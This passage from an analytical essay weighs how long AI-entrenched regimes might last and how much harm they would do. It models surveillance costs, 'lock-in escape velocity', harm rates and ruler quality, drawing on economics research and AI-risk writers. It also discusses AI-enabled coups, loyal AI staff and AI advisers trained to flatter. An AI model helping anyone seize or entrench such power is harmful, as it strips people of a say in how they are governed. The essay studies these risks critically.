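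People could still revolt, so a regime would want to catch them while they were organising. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which one loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting eight graphics processors cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. If it kept falling at the slowest of those rates, the cost would be about $2,400 after twenty years. At the fastest, it would be less than $300 after ten.

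They suspect that a dominant regime could need much less surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from acquiring very powerful weapons or escaping into space. If it could design its citizens to approve of it, as MacAskill suggests, it might not need to watch them at all.

Today's systems are much cruder, but governments already use them to prevent protests. The Signal (2023) describes how the Russian authorities first used facial recognition to identify people who had attended demonstrations, then, after the invasion of Ukraine, began using it to intercept protesters on their way. The American think tank CNAS (2020) pointed out that such surveillance needs far fewer people than the Stasi did, and that citizens who expect to be watched start to censor themselves.

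The best-known attempt to measure facial recognition's effect on unrest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the months after unrest. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places that buy the most also have the most unrest. The economists therefore compared what happened in different areas during weather that makes protests more likely. They found that the same weather led to less unrest in areas that had already invested more in facial recognition.

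This is good evidence that AI surveillance suppresses some protests, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Areas that invested heavily in AI might also have had better police. The outcome measured was also the number of reported incidents over a few years, not the survival of a regime over centuries.

Later research gives reasons to expect AI to help rulers unevenly. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian, starts from the fact that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising the alarm. In a country of ten million people with 1,000 serious plotters, a system that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 990 plotters along with about 100,000 innocent people. If a higher threshold lowered those rates to 80% and 0.1%, the system would flag only about 10,000 innocent people but miss 200 plotters instead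 of 10. Repressing innocent people creates new opponents, and missing plotters leaves the regime open to surprise. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that regimes therefore swing between tightening and loosening control, and give China as an example.

Better AI would lower both error rates, which should make the dilemma less severe. It would disappear only if the AI hardly ever made mistakes, or if the regime no longer had to care about backlash because it had soldiers that never defected.

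*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) also provides evidence, though less direct, by comparing six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China.

Researchers found that features that help repression, such as centralised personal data and human overseers who don't do their job, occur in both democracies and autocracies. Someone who took over a democracy might therefore inherit much of what they needed to repress people.

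So far, surveillance has not ended public protest. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* observes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still holds street protests, although there might have been more without the surveillance.

Dictatorships seem to be lasting longer. Democracy Digest reports an analysis by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright in which the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 since. They connect the change to digital technology, but the Cold War had also ended, and fragile military regimes had become less common. Most of the AI in question didn't exist in 2000. If ordinary dictatorships now last 25 years for reasons unrelated to advanced AI, then AI would multiply their expected duration by a smaller factor. In the earlier example, where 5% of seizures lead to 10,000-year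 regimes, that multiplier would fall from 34 to 21.

### Foreign rivals

A regime that controlled its own population completely could still lose a war. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky argues that technology could plausibly deal with ageing, generational change, natural disasters and a government's limited knowledge of what its people are doing. He sees no similar reason to expect technology to end competition between societies, which he considers the hardest source of change to remove.

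Karnofsky was responding to a critique on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. He reads it as implying that competition would continue and would favour beings who spend nearly all their time working, because populations would grow until only constant work could support them. No particular regime would then be assured of lasting. That future is not reassuring either, but it would undermine the claim that seized power could become permanent.

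Karnofsky gives three reasons why military competition might end anyway. Whoever first automated scientific research might get the equivalent of several centuries ahead of rivals who had been only months behind. The major powers might agree to divide up territory, including space, and find a way to enforce the agreement. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. He is unsure whether any of these will happen.

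The last two possibilities matter for a coup in a single country, because neither requires the coup's leader to conquer the world. MacAskill argues that a national regime could last indefinitely if it could keep its share of global power, and that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building it into all their military and police AI. He admits that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, which shows that a state can stay closed and repressive for a long time next to a much richer and freer neighbour, but 78 years is a small fraction of a thousand years.

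Foreign countries can change a regime without invading it. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government decided to rearm. A regime with rivals has to keep up with their technology, even if it would prefer that nothing changed.

### New technologies and ideas

Technology can also undermine a regime from within, by changing which groups are powerful and which ideas spread. Farming allowed people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues offer two reasons why such changes might stop mattering. People might eventually invent every important technology. Long before that, a regime with overwhelming power and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted could probably adopt each new invention before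 a weaker group could use it to take over.

A regime that was still worried could halt research and even forbid certain kinds of philosophy, which could preserve values that might not survive careful thought. Only a regime without serious rivals, such as a world government, could do this safely. A single country that stagnated would repeat Japan's experience.

Finnveden and colleagues are "especially confident" that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because stagnation is possible. They think their arguments about storing goals and maintaining dominance are solid. They are less sure that AI staff would stay loyal, because they can't identify and rule out every way goals might drift, but they still think it more likely than not that a regime could practically eliminate drift. They put the chance that stability is feasible for trillions of years at 20% or more.

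These judgements are about what people could do with human-level AI and a solution to alignment, and give little indication of whether anyone will do it. They also assume an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's major powers might agree to create one. Someone who seized a single state would start with far less power, and would have to win that dominance or find a way to stay secure without it.

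### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill describes how rulers could entrench themselves gradually. He imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will hold it for another twenty, and use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The regime might therefore become impossible to stop well before it has the technology to last forever.

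To see how this could work, suppose each term in power is twice as long as the last, starting with ten years. The chance of losing power is 10% in the first term, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving every term is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

About 81% of such regimes never fall. Nearly all the risk of falling comes early, and 83% survive the first three terms, which together last 70 years.

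Now suppose the chance of losing power stays at 10% in every term. Every regime eventually falls, because the chance of surviving every term shrinks toward zero as the terms add up. About half fall within 1,300 years, while 35% last more than 10,000. Yet the expected duration is infinite, because each term adds 1.8 times as many expected years as the one before. A regime has a 90% chance of completing the first 10-year term, which adds 9 expected years. The second term adds 20 × 0.81 = 16.2 years, and the third adds 40 × 0.729 = 29.2.

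| Chance of losing power in each term | Regimes that never fall | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, then halving | 81% | No finite limit |
| 50%, then halving | 29% | No finite limit |
| Always 10% | None | No finite limit |
| Always 60% | None | At most 50 years |

The case with a 50% risk of collapse in the first decade is the closest to an ordinary dictatorship, since a regime with an average duration of 15 years has about an even chance of falling in its first ten. Rulers who started with no special advantage would still have a 29% chance of making their regime permanent if they halved that risk every decade.

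This would be hard for the rulers to achieve. Because each term is twice as long as the last, the yearly risk must halve each term just to keep the risk per term at 10%. To halve the risk per term, the yearly risk must fall by three-quarters. If the rulers couldn't reduce even one threat, the risk per term would eventually rise. For example, if they faced a constant 0.1% yearly risk of foreign conquest, they would have a 47% chance of losing power during their seventh term, which lasts 640 years, and a 72% chance during their eighth.

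History offers only weak support for escape velocity. Djuve and colleagues found that older regimes are usually less likely to fall than young ones, as we would expect if rulers used their time in power to entrench themselves. But we would see the same pattern even if no regime became more secure with age, because fragile regimes would collapse early and those that survived would mostly be the ones that were sturdy from the start.

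AI might give rulers a stronger reason to try to make their power last indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up research and politics so much that people would live through many wars and upheavals in a short time. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe until old age might then need institutions far more stable than any that exist today. Once they had built those, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

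### How likely is a very long regime?

Published estimates range from 0.3% to 23%, but they are estimates of different things.

Caplan's 5% estimate for a thousand-year totalitarian world government isn't conditional on any particular technology. He would lower it to 3% if cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality became available and parents remained free to decide whether to use it, and raise it to 10% if governments regulated the screening extensively. On Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously.

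The 0.3% estimate from 80,000 Hours covers roughly the next century and includes the chance that the necessary technology never arrives. If technology does make entrenchment possible, their figures imply a 1.25% chance that someone tries it and succeeds. If someone also tries, the chance of success is 5%.

The pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) gives a much higher estimate in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted on 26 November 2026 on the discussion site LessWrong and in Forethought's newsletter. nonplus estimates that if superintelligence arrives this century and someone solves alignment, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The number combines gut estimates with a simple model that also relies on them, and nonplus gives wide ranges.

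Most of that 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, because the government would probably notice that the company was becoming too powerful and could stop it.

| Source | Estimate | Event | What it assumes |
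|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 5% | A totalitarian world government arises within 1,000 years and lasts 1,000 or more | Nothing further |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.3% | Someone entrenches totalitarian rule within about a century | Nothing further |
| 80,000 Hours | 1.25% | The same | Technology makes entrenchment possible |
| nonplus | 23% | Fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment |

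Caplan's estimate, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.5% per century, close to the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Caplan's estimate depends mostly on whether the world unites under one government, while the 80,000 Hours estimate depends mostly on AI.

We can make the highest estimate more comparable by multiplying it by the chance that its assumptions hold. If superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving this century, and alignment had a 50% chance of being solved given superintelligence, the 23% would become about 7%. That is still more than twenty times the estimate from 80,000 Hours. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. A few people could control the future without being totalitarian, and an autocrat who already rules a country could gain that control without a coup.

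The rest of the gap probably comes from different estimates of how easily an attempt would succeed. The 80,000 Hours figures imply only a 5% chance of success once the technology exists, even if someone were certain to try. That chance is low because of technical difficulties and the resistance 80,000 Hours expects. nonplus expects governments to stop most companies that try, but thinks it considerably more likely that nobody will be able to stop a government.

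## Does a regime do the same harm in every year it lasts?

A regime could last 10,000 years and still do most of its harm in the first few decades. Most of the calculations so far treat a regime's thousandth year as being as harmful as its first. But a government with no enemies left has less reason to kill people, so the yearly harm might fall a long way. It might also rise, if the rulers keep making mistakes that nobody else can correct.

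### What the harm consists of

Killing is the easiest harm to count. Regimes also imprison and torture people, and frighten many more into silence. Everyone outside the ruling group loses their say in how they are governed. Many people think this loss is bad in itself, and it leads to other harms if rulers neglect people who can't vote them out. Researchers have tried to measure two of those harms, lower incomes and worse health.

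*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of the effect on income. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counts 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Dictatorships often fall during recessions, so new democracies start out poorer than usual, which makes simple before-and-after comparisons misleading. The paper therefore adjusts for each country's income over the previous four years and for permanent differences between countries. It finds that 25 years after a country became democratic, its GDP per person was about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. Two other methods give similar results. Moves away from democracy seem to reduce income by about as much, though that estimate is less precise.

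The income gap between democracies and dictatorships takes decades to develop. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years. A 15-year dictatorship would therefore end before most of the loss appeared, but the country would then take decades to recover. In the main model, each year without democracy costs a country about a fifth of one year's income, spread over the years that follow. The total loss is therefore roughly proportional to how long the regime lasts, even though the annual loss starts small.

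Other economists have found smaller effects. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average long-run gain in income from democracy of about 10%. *Democracy in decline* is closer to a power grab, because it covers countries that went from democracy to autocracy. Their incomes fell by about 1.5% on average, and by 4% to 6% after two decades. We should be cautious about the exact timing, because studies of this kind can reliably detect even a large effect of democracy on income only in the long run, as Doucette (2024) showed in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*

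Power grabs may do more economic damage than autocracy in general, because they put one person or a small group in charge. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates such "personalist" autocracies from "institutional" ones, where a party or other institutions limit the ruler. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutional autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Those are raw averages, but the pattern held in a model like that of Acemoglu and colleagues. Autocracies had significantly lower incomes on five of the eight measures of autocracy tested, and wherever this penalty appeared, it was concentrated in personalist regimes.

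*The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) examines 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and stayed that way. It compares each one with a weighted average of countries that remained autocratic, with weights chosen to match its income, education, urbanisation and child mortality. It excludes the effect of HIV because foreign donors paid for much of its treatment under both kinds of government. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15 was 3% higher in the new democracies, and the gap was still growing. If a 15-year-old could otherwise expect to live another 55 years, 3% is about 20 months.

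Elections seem to be an important part of the explanation. When Bollyky and colleagues removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, its link with deaths from heart disease, tuberculosis and road injuries was no longer statistically significant. *Democracy in decline* also attributes most of the income loss to the erosion of free and fair elections. Both results are observational, but they suggest that people are worse off when their rulers don't have to answer to them, as would be the case under a permanent regime.

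### When the harm fades

Suppose the harm rate falls by 5% every year. If we count the harm done in the first year as one unit, the second year adds 0.95 units, the third about 0.90, and so on. A regime that lasted forever would do 1/0.05 = 20 units of harm in total. A regime that lasted exactly 15 years would do

(1 − 0.95¹⁵) / 0.05 ≈ 10.7 units

The permanent regime would therefore do only 1.9 times as much harm as the 15-year one. If one seizure in twenty led to a permanent regime, as in the earlier example, expected harm would rise by about 4%. With a constant harm rate and 10,000-year regimes, it rose 34-fold. (Discounting involves similar arithmetic, but it counts later harm for less, whereas here there is less harm to count.)

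Duration matters somewhat more if the harm rate falls more slowly. If it fell by 1% a year, the permanent regime would do about seven times as much harm as the 15-year one.

It matters much more whether the harm rate falls all the way to zero. In the table below, the harm rate starts at one unit a year, and the gap between it and a floor shrinks by 5% each year. The last column shows the duration multiplier if 5% of seizures lead to 10,000-year regimes and the rest to 15-year ones.

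| Floor, as a share of first-year harm | Harm from a 15-year regime | Harm from a 10,000-year regime | Duration multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10.7 units | 20 units | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 10.7 units | 30 units | 1.09 |
| 1% | 10.8 units | 120 units | 1.5 |
| 10% | 11.2 units | 1,018 units | 5.5 |
| 100% (no decline) | 15 units | 10,000 units | 34 |

Even a very low level of yearly harm adds up if it persists for 10,000 years. If that level is above about 0.2% of the harm done in the first year, it does more harm in total than the part that fades over time. A regime could therefore become 99% less harmful than it was at first and still do most of its harm after the terror had ended.

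### Would secure rulers treat people better?

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) gives the classic reason to expect that rulers who plan to stay in power will do less harm each year than those who don't. A "roving bandit" takes everything and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" can take more in the long run by taking only part of what people produce, as taxes, and protecting them from other thieves. Olson's example is China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. Most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to the bandits he drove out, even though he taxed them heavily.

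A ruler has this incentive to let the country prosper only if he expects to stay in power. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax, and ignore interest. A ruler who expects to last 15 years would collect 75 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the factory. One who expects to last more than 20 years does better by leaving it alone. Olson thought subjects therefore had good reason to be sincere when they wished their king a long life. By the same reasoning, a permanent ruler would have the strongest incentive to let the country prosper.

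Olson's ruler still takes as much as he can, raising taxes until any further rise would reduce his revenue. If he receives a third of any increase in national income, he won't spend a dollar on roads or schools unless it raises national income by at least three dollars. A project that returned two dollars for each dollar spent would benefit the country but lose him money. He would turn such projects down every year, however long he ruled.

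Rulers may also want something other than revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this objection in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), pointing out that Stalin and Mao were not profit-maximisers. Olson himself noted that most of the harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. A secure ruler could pursue all of these for longer.

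The most serious problem for Olson's argument is that his ruler protects people because they produce what he taxes. If AI did nearly all the work, a ruler could become richer without keeping anyone else healthy, educated or even alive. So although AI could give rulers a longer time horizon, it could also remove the reason their subjects would benefit from it.

A regime that is secure in power might also repress people less. 80,000 Hours points out that autocrats repress people partly to protect their power, so leaders who were certain to stay in power forever would have no rational reason to censor people or torture dissidents. They might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. And a regime that was secure only because of mass surveillance would have to continue it.

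The Soviet Union and China both became much less deadly while the same party remained in power, so the harm rate can fall a long way without a change of regime. Caplan noted on Econlib that the Soviet Union greatly reduced its internal killing after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death. But both improvements followed the death of a ruler, and a permanent regime might prevent such improvements by keeping the ruler alive or having AI carry on his policies.

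A regime can do much of its killing years after it takes power. The Khmer Rouge killed on a huge scale immediately, but Mao's worst famine began about a decade after the revolution, and the Cultural Revolution started in 1966, when his party had ruled for 17 years. The Nazis had been in power for eight years when they began the systematic mass murder of Europe's Jews. A regime needs to eliminate its original rivals only once, but its rulers can later choose new victims or start disastrous projects.

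Finally, 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could let most people live in far better material conditions than the richest do today, if those in power allowed it. That would probably prevent hunger and many early deaths. It would not necessarily make the loss of income less serious, because a free society might have been richer still. Economists often assume that losing a fifth of your income is equally bad whether you are rich or poor. But if extra money eventually stops improving people's lives, the loss matters less as people get richer.

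### Long rule and uncorrected mistakes

The record of long-serving rulers is less encouraging than Olson's theory. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. They found that each additional year in office reduced annual growth by 0.13 percentage points, which makes growth 2.6 points lower after 20 years. By then, income per person would be more than a fifth lower than if growth had not slowed. Inflation was also higher and democratic institutions were weaker under long-serving rulers.

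We can't extrapolate these numbers to centuries, because no ruler in the data had been in office for more than 46 years. If the trend continued, annual growth would be 13 percentage points lower after a century and 130 points lower after a millennium, which is absurd. The study also measures how long individual rulers served, and a regime can outlast many of them.

Whether long rule would do similar damage in a permanent regime depends on why it does damage now. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that ageing rulers have less time left to benefit from a healthy economy, so they start to behave more like roving bandits. A ruler who didn't expect to die or lose power would not have this problem. The two also describe a "disinformation trap", in which subordinates are afraid to report bad news and the ruler, knowing this, stops trusting anyone. Loyal AI advisers might report more honestly, although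 they could also be trained to flatter. The version published in 2014 adds that power may change a ruler's personality, an effect that could get worse the longer he lived.

Oil-producing countries may be the best guide to an economy run by AI, because their rulers can also get rich without relying on most people's work. Papaioannou and van Zanden found no clear effect of long rule on economic growth in these countries, which is a reason to doubt that economic damage would keep increasing in a permanent regime. We can infer little from it about how the rulers would treat people they didn't need.

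A permanent regime could also preserve mistakes that other societies would eventually correct. 80,000 Hours asks us to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. If a Roman government had permanently entrenched slavery, it would have harmed new people in every generation, even if no ruler became crueller. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' views. Rulers who never died, or who chose what later generations would value, could stop that process.

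Because the harm rate is measured against the alternative, it could rise even if life under the regime never got worse. Suppose the regime banned medical research to protect itself. Its people might be no sicker in its third century than in its first, but by then a free society might have cured many of the diseases that were still killing them. The gap would keep growing until the free society ran out of useful things to discover.

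The harm rate also depends on how many people the regime rules. If the regime did the same harm to each person but ruled ten times as many people in later centuries, it would do ten times as much harm each year. Population growth can't continue indefinitely on one planet, since growth of 1% a year would multiply the population by about 21,000 in a thousand years. A regime that settled space could grow for much longer, and most of its victims might then be born long after the seizure of power.

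### Subjects designed to approve

MacAskill thinks that people in a dictatorship with very advanced AI would probably endorse their leader, because the regime would have designed them to. Most of them might be digital minds, whose makers could choose their preferences, and it might eventually be possible to choose the preferences of biological children too. If the harm of dictatorship is mainly fear and coercion, that harm might almost disappear, since nobody would dissent.

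But approval alone doesn't show that people are doing well. A regime could design subjects who approved of it even while they were hungry or in pain. Complaints are normally evidence that something is wrong, and they sometimes get it fixed. If subjects would approve of any treatment, their approval would not be evidence of how the regime was treating them. We would have to look at their health, their experiences and what they were able to do with their lives.

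The case is harder if the subjects are also healthy and happy. If a good life consists of feeling good or getting what you want, they may have little to complain about. The regime would still have harmed anyone whose preferences it changed by force, but that harm would end with their generation. People born later who had never wanted anything else would not have lost anything they valued.

Many people would still think something was badly wrong, because the subjects could never question the values someone else had chosen for them. Parents shape their children's values too, but children can grow up to reject them. If that freedom matters even to people who don't want it, the harm continues for as long as the regime does. Whether it matters to them is a disagreement about what makes a life go well, which better evidence about dictatorships won't settle.

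### What could continue for thousands of years

The harms of consolidating power grow least with time, because rulers can kill their original rivals and take their property only once, and a secure regime may need less repression. But losing any say in government, neglected public services and mistakes that nobody can correct harm every generation. These harms are less dramatic, but some could easily exceed the 0.2% floor.

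Suppose a regime rules 50 million people and kills 100,000 of them in its first year. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, the killing takes away 4 million years of life. Now suppose that worse health care shortens lives by 20 months, in line with the difference Bollyky and colleagues found. About 700,000 people die each year in a country of that size, so the annual loss would be nearly 1.2 million years of life. That is 29% of the loss from the first year's killing. A permanent floor at that level would give a duration multiplier of about 13. If the health loss were only a tenth as large, the floor would be about 3% and the multiplier about 2.4.

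Advanced medicine might remove this loss entirely if the rulers shared it. If they also stopped killing people and let the economy flourish, the argument would depend mostly on how bad it is to live without political freedom. In this example, 0.2% of the first year's killing is 200 deaths. If depriving 50 million people of any say in their government for a year is at least as bad as killing 200 of them, the loss of freedom over 10,000 years would do more harm than the original terror.

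## Does the argument hold if the rulers might be good?

The harm rate compares a regime with the alternative, so it is negative if the people who seize power govern better than whoever they displaced. A regime that lasts a thousand years would then bring a thousand years of benefit, and the prospect of longer regimes would be a reason to welcome seizures of power.

The possibility that rulers might be good doesn't change the duration multiplier. If regimes last 34 times as long on average, and good and bad rulers last equally long, seizures have 34 times the effect. But the multiplier doesn't determine whether that effect is good or bad on balance.

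### Adding up good and bad rulers

Suppose a seized regime has a 40% chance of being one unit a year better than the alternative and a 60% chance of being one unit a year worse. The expected loss is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 units a year

The expected loss is 3 units over 15 years and 2,000 units over 10,000 years. With even odds, it would be zero however long the regime lasted.

The expected loss could be just as large even if most rulers were good. If four rulers in five improved things by one unit a year, but the fifth made them worse by five, the expected loss would again be 0.2 units a year. Ordinary politics may well look like this. A very good dictator might improve somewhat on a competent democracy, but a regime like the Khmer Rouge is vastly worse than a competent democracy. Rulers with advanced AI could also do far more good, so it is less clear that the worst outcomes would outweigh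 the best in their case.

The calculation changes again if bad rulers hold on to power longer than good ones. Suppose good rulers leave after 20 years and bad ones stay for 1,000. The expected loss is then

0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 20 = 592 units

The average regime in this example lasts 608 years. Multiplying that by the average harm of 0.2 units a year would give about 122 units, roughly a fifth of the correct expected loss. With these durations, about 98% of rulers would have to be good for the expected loss to fall to zero.

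A good ruler might leave early because they restored elections, while a bad one who feared punishment would use every available tool to stay. But a good ruler might also stay, thinking it irresponsible to leave if they believed the next government would undo their work. If good rulers stayed for 1,000 years and bad ones were removed after 20, seizures would have an expected benefit of 388 units. That would require a way to remove bad rulers but not good ones. Elections sometimes do this, but an entrenched regime would have disabled them.

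### Evidence from leaders who died in office

All this would matter little if a country's wealth, geography and institutions determined how well it did, whoever was in charge. In *Do Leaders Matter*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. Simply comparing growth under different leaders is misleading, because recessions can bring down governments and booms can keep them in office. They therefore looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the state of the economy.

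Their data covered 1,108 national leaders between 1945 and 2000 and included 57 such deaths with enough economic data to study. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether growth rose or fell more than it usually did in that country.

It did. The variance of these changes was 31% higher around leaders' deaths than at other times. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the extra variance implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six) adds

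√(0.31 × 6² / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

This assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to their predecessor's. If successive leaders tend to be alike, the true effect is larger.

Among autocrats, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect of autocrats was strongest where they ruled without political parties or a legislature. It also seemed somewhat stronger among those who took power in a coup, though Jones and Olken considered that evidence much less conclusive. In Mozambique, one of their most dramatic examples, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986.

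These results show that unchecked rulers matter a great deal, but not that they are bad. Growth hardly changed on average when a leader died, because some successors were better and others worse. So the study is also good evidence that an exceptional autocrat could do a lot of good.

When a country stops replacing its rulers, its future depends much more on how good one ruler is, and it can't replace a bad one. Suppose growth under an average autocrat is 2% a year, and ten rulers serve seven years each. The standard deviation of growth across individual rulers is 2.1 percentage points, but good and bad rulers partly offset each other, so for average growth over the 70 years it is 2.1/√10, or about 0.7 points. If the ten are one standard deviation worse than expected, the country ends up a little less than two-thirds as rich as it would have been under average rulers. If a single ruler who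 is one standard deviation below average stays for all 70 years, it ends up less than a quarter as rich. A single ruler who is equally far above average would make it about four times as rich.

The study gives less support to the idea that bad rulers last longer. If the worst leaders tended to stay longest, growth should have improved most when long-serving leaders died. Jones and Olken found no such pattern, but their sample of 57 deaths may be too small to detect it. Papaioannou and van Zanden did find that growth falls with each additional year a ruler stays in office. The loss of 592 units therefore illustrates what could happen if AI helped bad rulers stay in power, but the evidence on past leaders doesn't clearly show how likely that is.

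It is hard to identify good rulers even with hindsight. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth, and found that few of the contributions were statistically significant. Someone who backed a permanent ruler would have to judge that ruler in advance, and on much more than growth.

### Who ends up in power

80,000 Hours gives two reasons why the winners of a struggle for power might be better than we fear, though it doesn't find the case for optimism particularly compelling. The struggle might select for unusually competent people. The winner might also have taken power reluctantly, because others were racing to build unsafe AI and concentrated power seemed the lesser evil. Reluctance would be more reassuring than competence, which makes a well-meaning ruler better but also makes a cruel one more dangerous.

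Abundance could also make rulers more generous. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for ivory and rubber, but a ruler with an enormous AI workforce wouldn't need to exploit anyone to get rich. Even a ruler who cared only slightly about strangers might give them comfortable lives if it cost almost nothing. This argument applies to selfish rulers, who are probably common, but not to those who enjoy dominating others or want to impose an ideology.

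A ruler might also improve with time. Someone who ruled for centuries, with no rivals to fear and an AI that gave honest advice, could discover mistakes in the values they started with, but only if they wanted to. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Tom Davidson, who led the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Rob Wiblin suggested that a sole ruler could ask an AI about moral philosophy but might not be interested in the answer. Davidson shared the worry. There may also be few people to push the ruler to reconsider. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes how a dictator could end up among yes-men who depend on them completely and won't argue for different values.

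Davidson is pessimistic mainly because he thinks power grabs select for nasty people. In his view, those who choose to seize power are unusually likely to be psychopathic, narcissistic, sadistic or Machiavellian, which would make them much worse dictators than people picked at random. He presents this as a general expectation, not a research finding.

Even a modest difference in willingness would have a large effect. As a made-up example, suppose 5% of the people in a position to seize power are malevolent, and they are ten times as likely as the rest to try. About a third of those who try would then be malevolent. In the past, plotters also needed allies, some of whom would refuse to follow someone they knew was cruel. If these refusals halved the malevolent plotters' chances of success, they would make up only about a fifth of the successful ones. AI that made allies unnecessary would bring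 their share back to about a third.

But Davidson gives a reason to think this selection is weaker than it first appears. He told 80,000 Hours that the most realistic threat from the head of an AI company is someone who follows their incentives, at each step doing whatever gets them a little more power, rather than someone who plans a takeover from the beginning. Many ordinary ambitious people behave like that. A ruler who took power this way might not be a sadist, but they would still have been willing to override everyone else's right to a say.

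Having power might make rulers worse. 80,000 Hours argues that even rulers who started with good intentions would have no incentive to keep promoting other people's interests once their power was secure, and could ignore those interests without repercussions when they were inconvenient. On the other hand, secure rulers would have less reason to repress anyone. Both effects are plausible, and no past ruler has been secure enough to show which is stronger.

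People living under a new regime might find it hard to tell whether their ruler meant well. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Davidson said that a president with a robot army would probably avoid using more force than necessary, because looking legitimate helps. A mild first few years would therefore be weak evidence of good intentions, and by the time people had stronger evidence, it might be too late to resist.

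### What a kind ruler would still cost

Even under a kind ruler, people would have no say in government. 80,000 Hours argues that the future could also be much less good than it might have been, because it would reflect a narrower set of values.

Davidson explains part of this loss in terms of trade. Suppose one person cares only about the environment and another wants to use distant stars for a grand project. If both have power, they can agree to protect the Earth and use the stars, and each gets almost everything they want. If one of them rules alone, the other's goal may be completely neglected, even though the ruler could have satisfied it by giving up very little.

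Forethought asks how many people should share power if we want the best possible future. Its simplest model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to promote them. "Rivals" also want vast resources, but for incompatible purposes. "Easygoers", by far the most common, are satisfied with a pleasant life for humanity in our own galaxy and don't care much about the rest. So the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies, and the value of the future is the share that goes to the bodhisattvas.

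If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the bodhisattvas' expected share with N powerholders is ½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ). The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. When that happens, the bodhisattvas get half on average.

| Number of powerholders | Expected share of the best possible future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
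| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% |

A lone ruler scores very badly in this model because they are almost certainly an easygoer. But the model counts only what happens in distant galaxies, so a kind ruler who filled the Milky Way with happy people would score zero. That will seem absurd to anyone who doubts that the future's value grows in proportion to the resources used well. Forethought admits that this assumption may be wrong, and thinks diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for sharing power, although they would also make one kind ruler's happy galaxy count as a great success.

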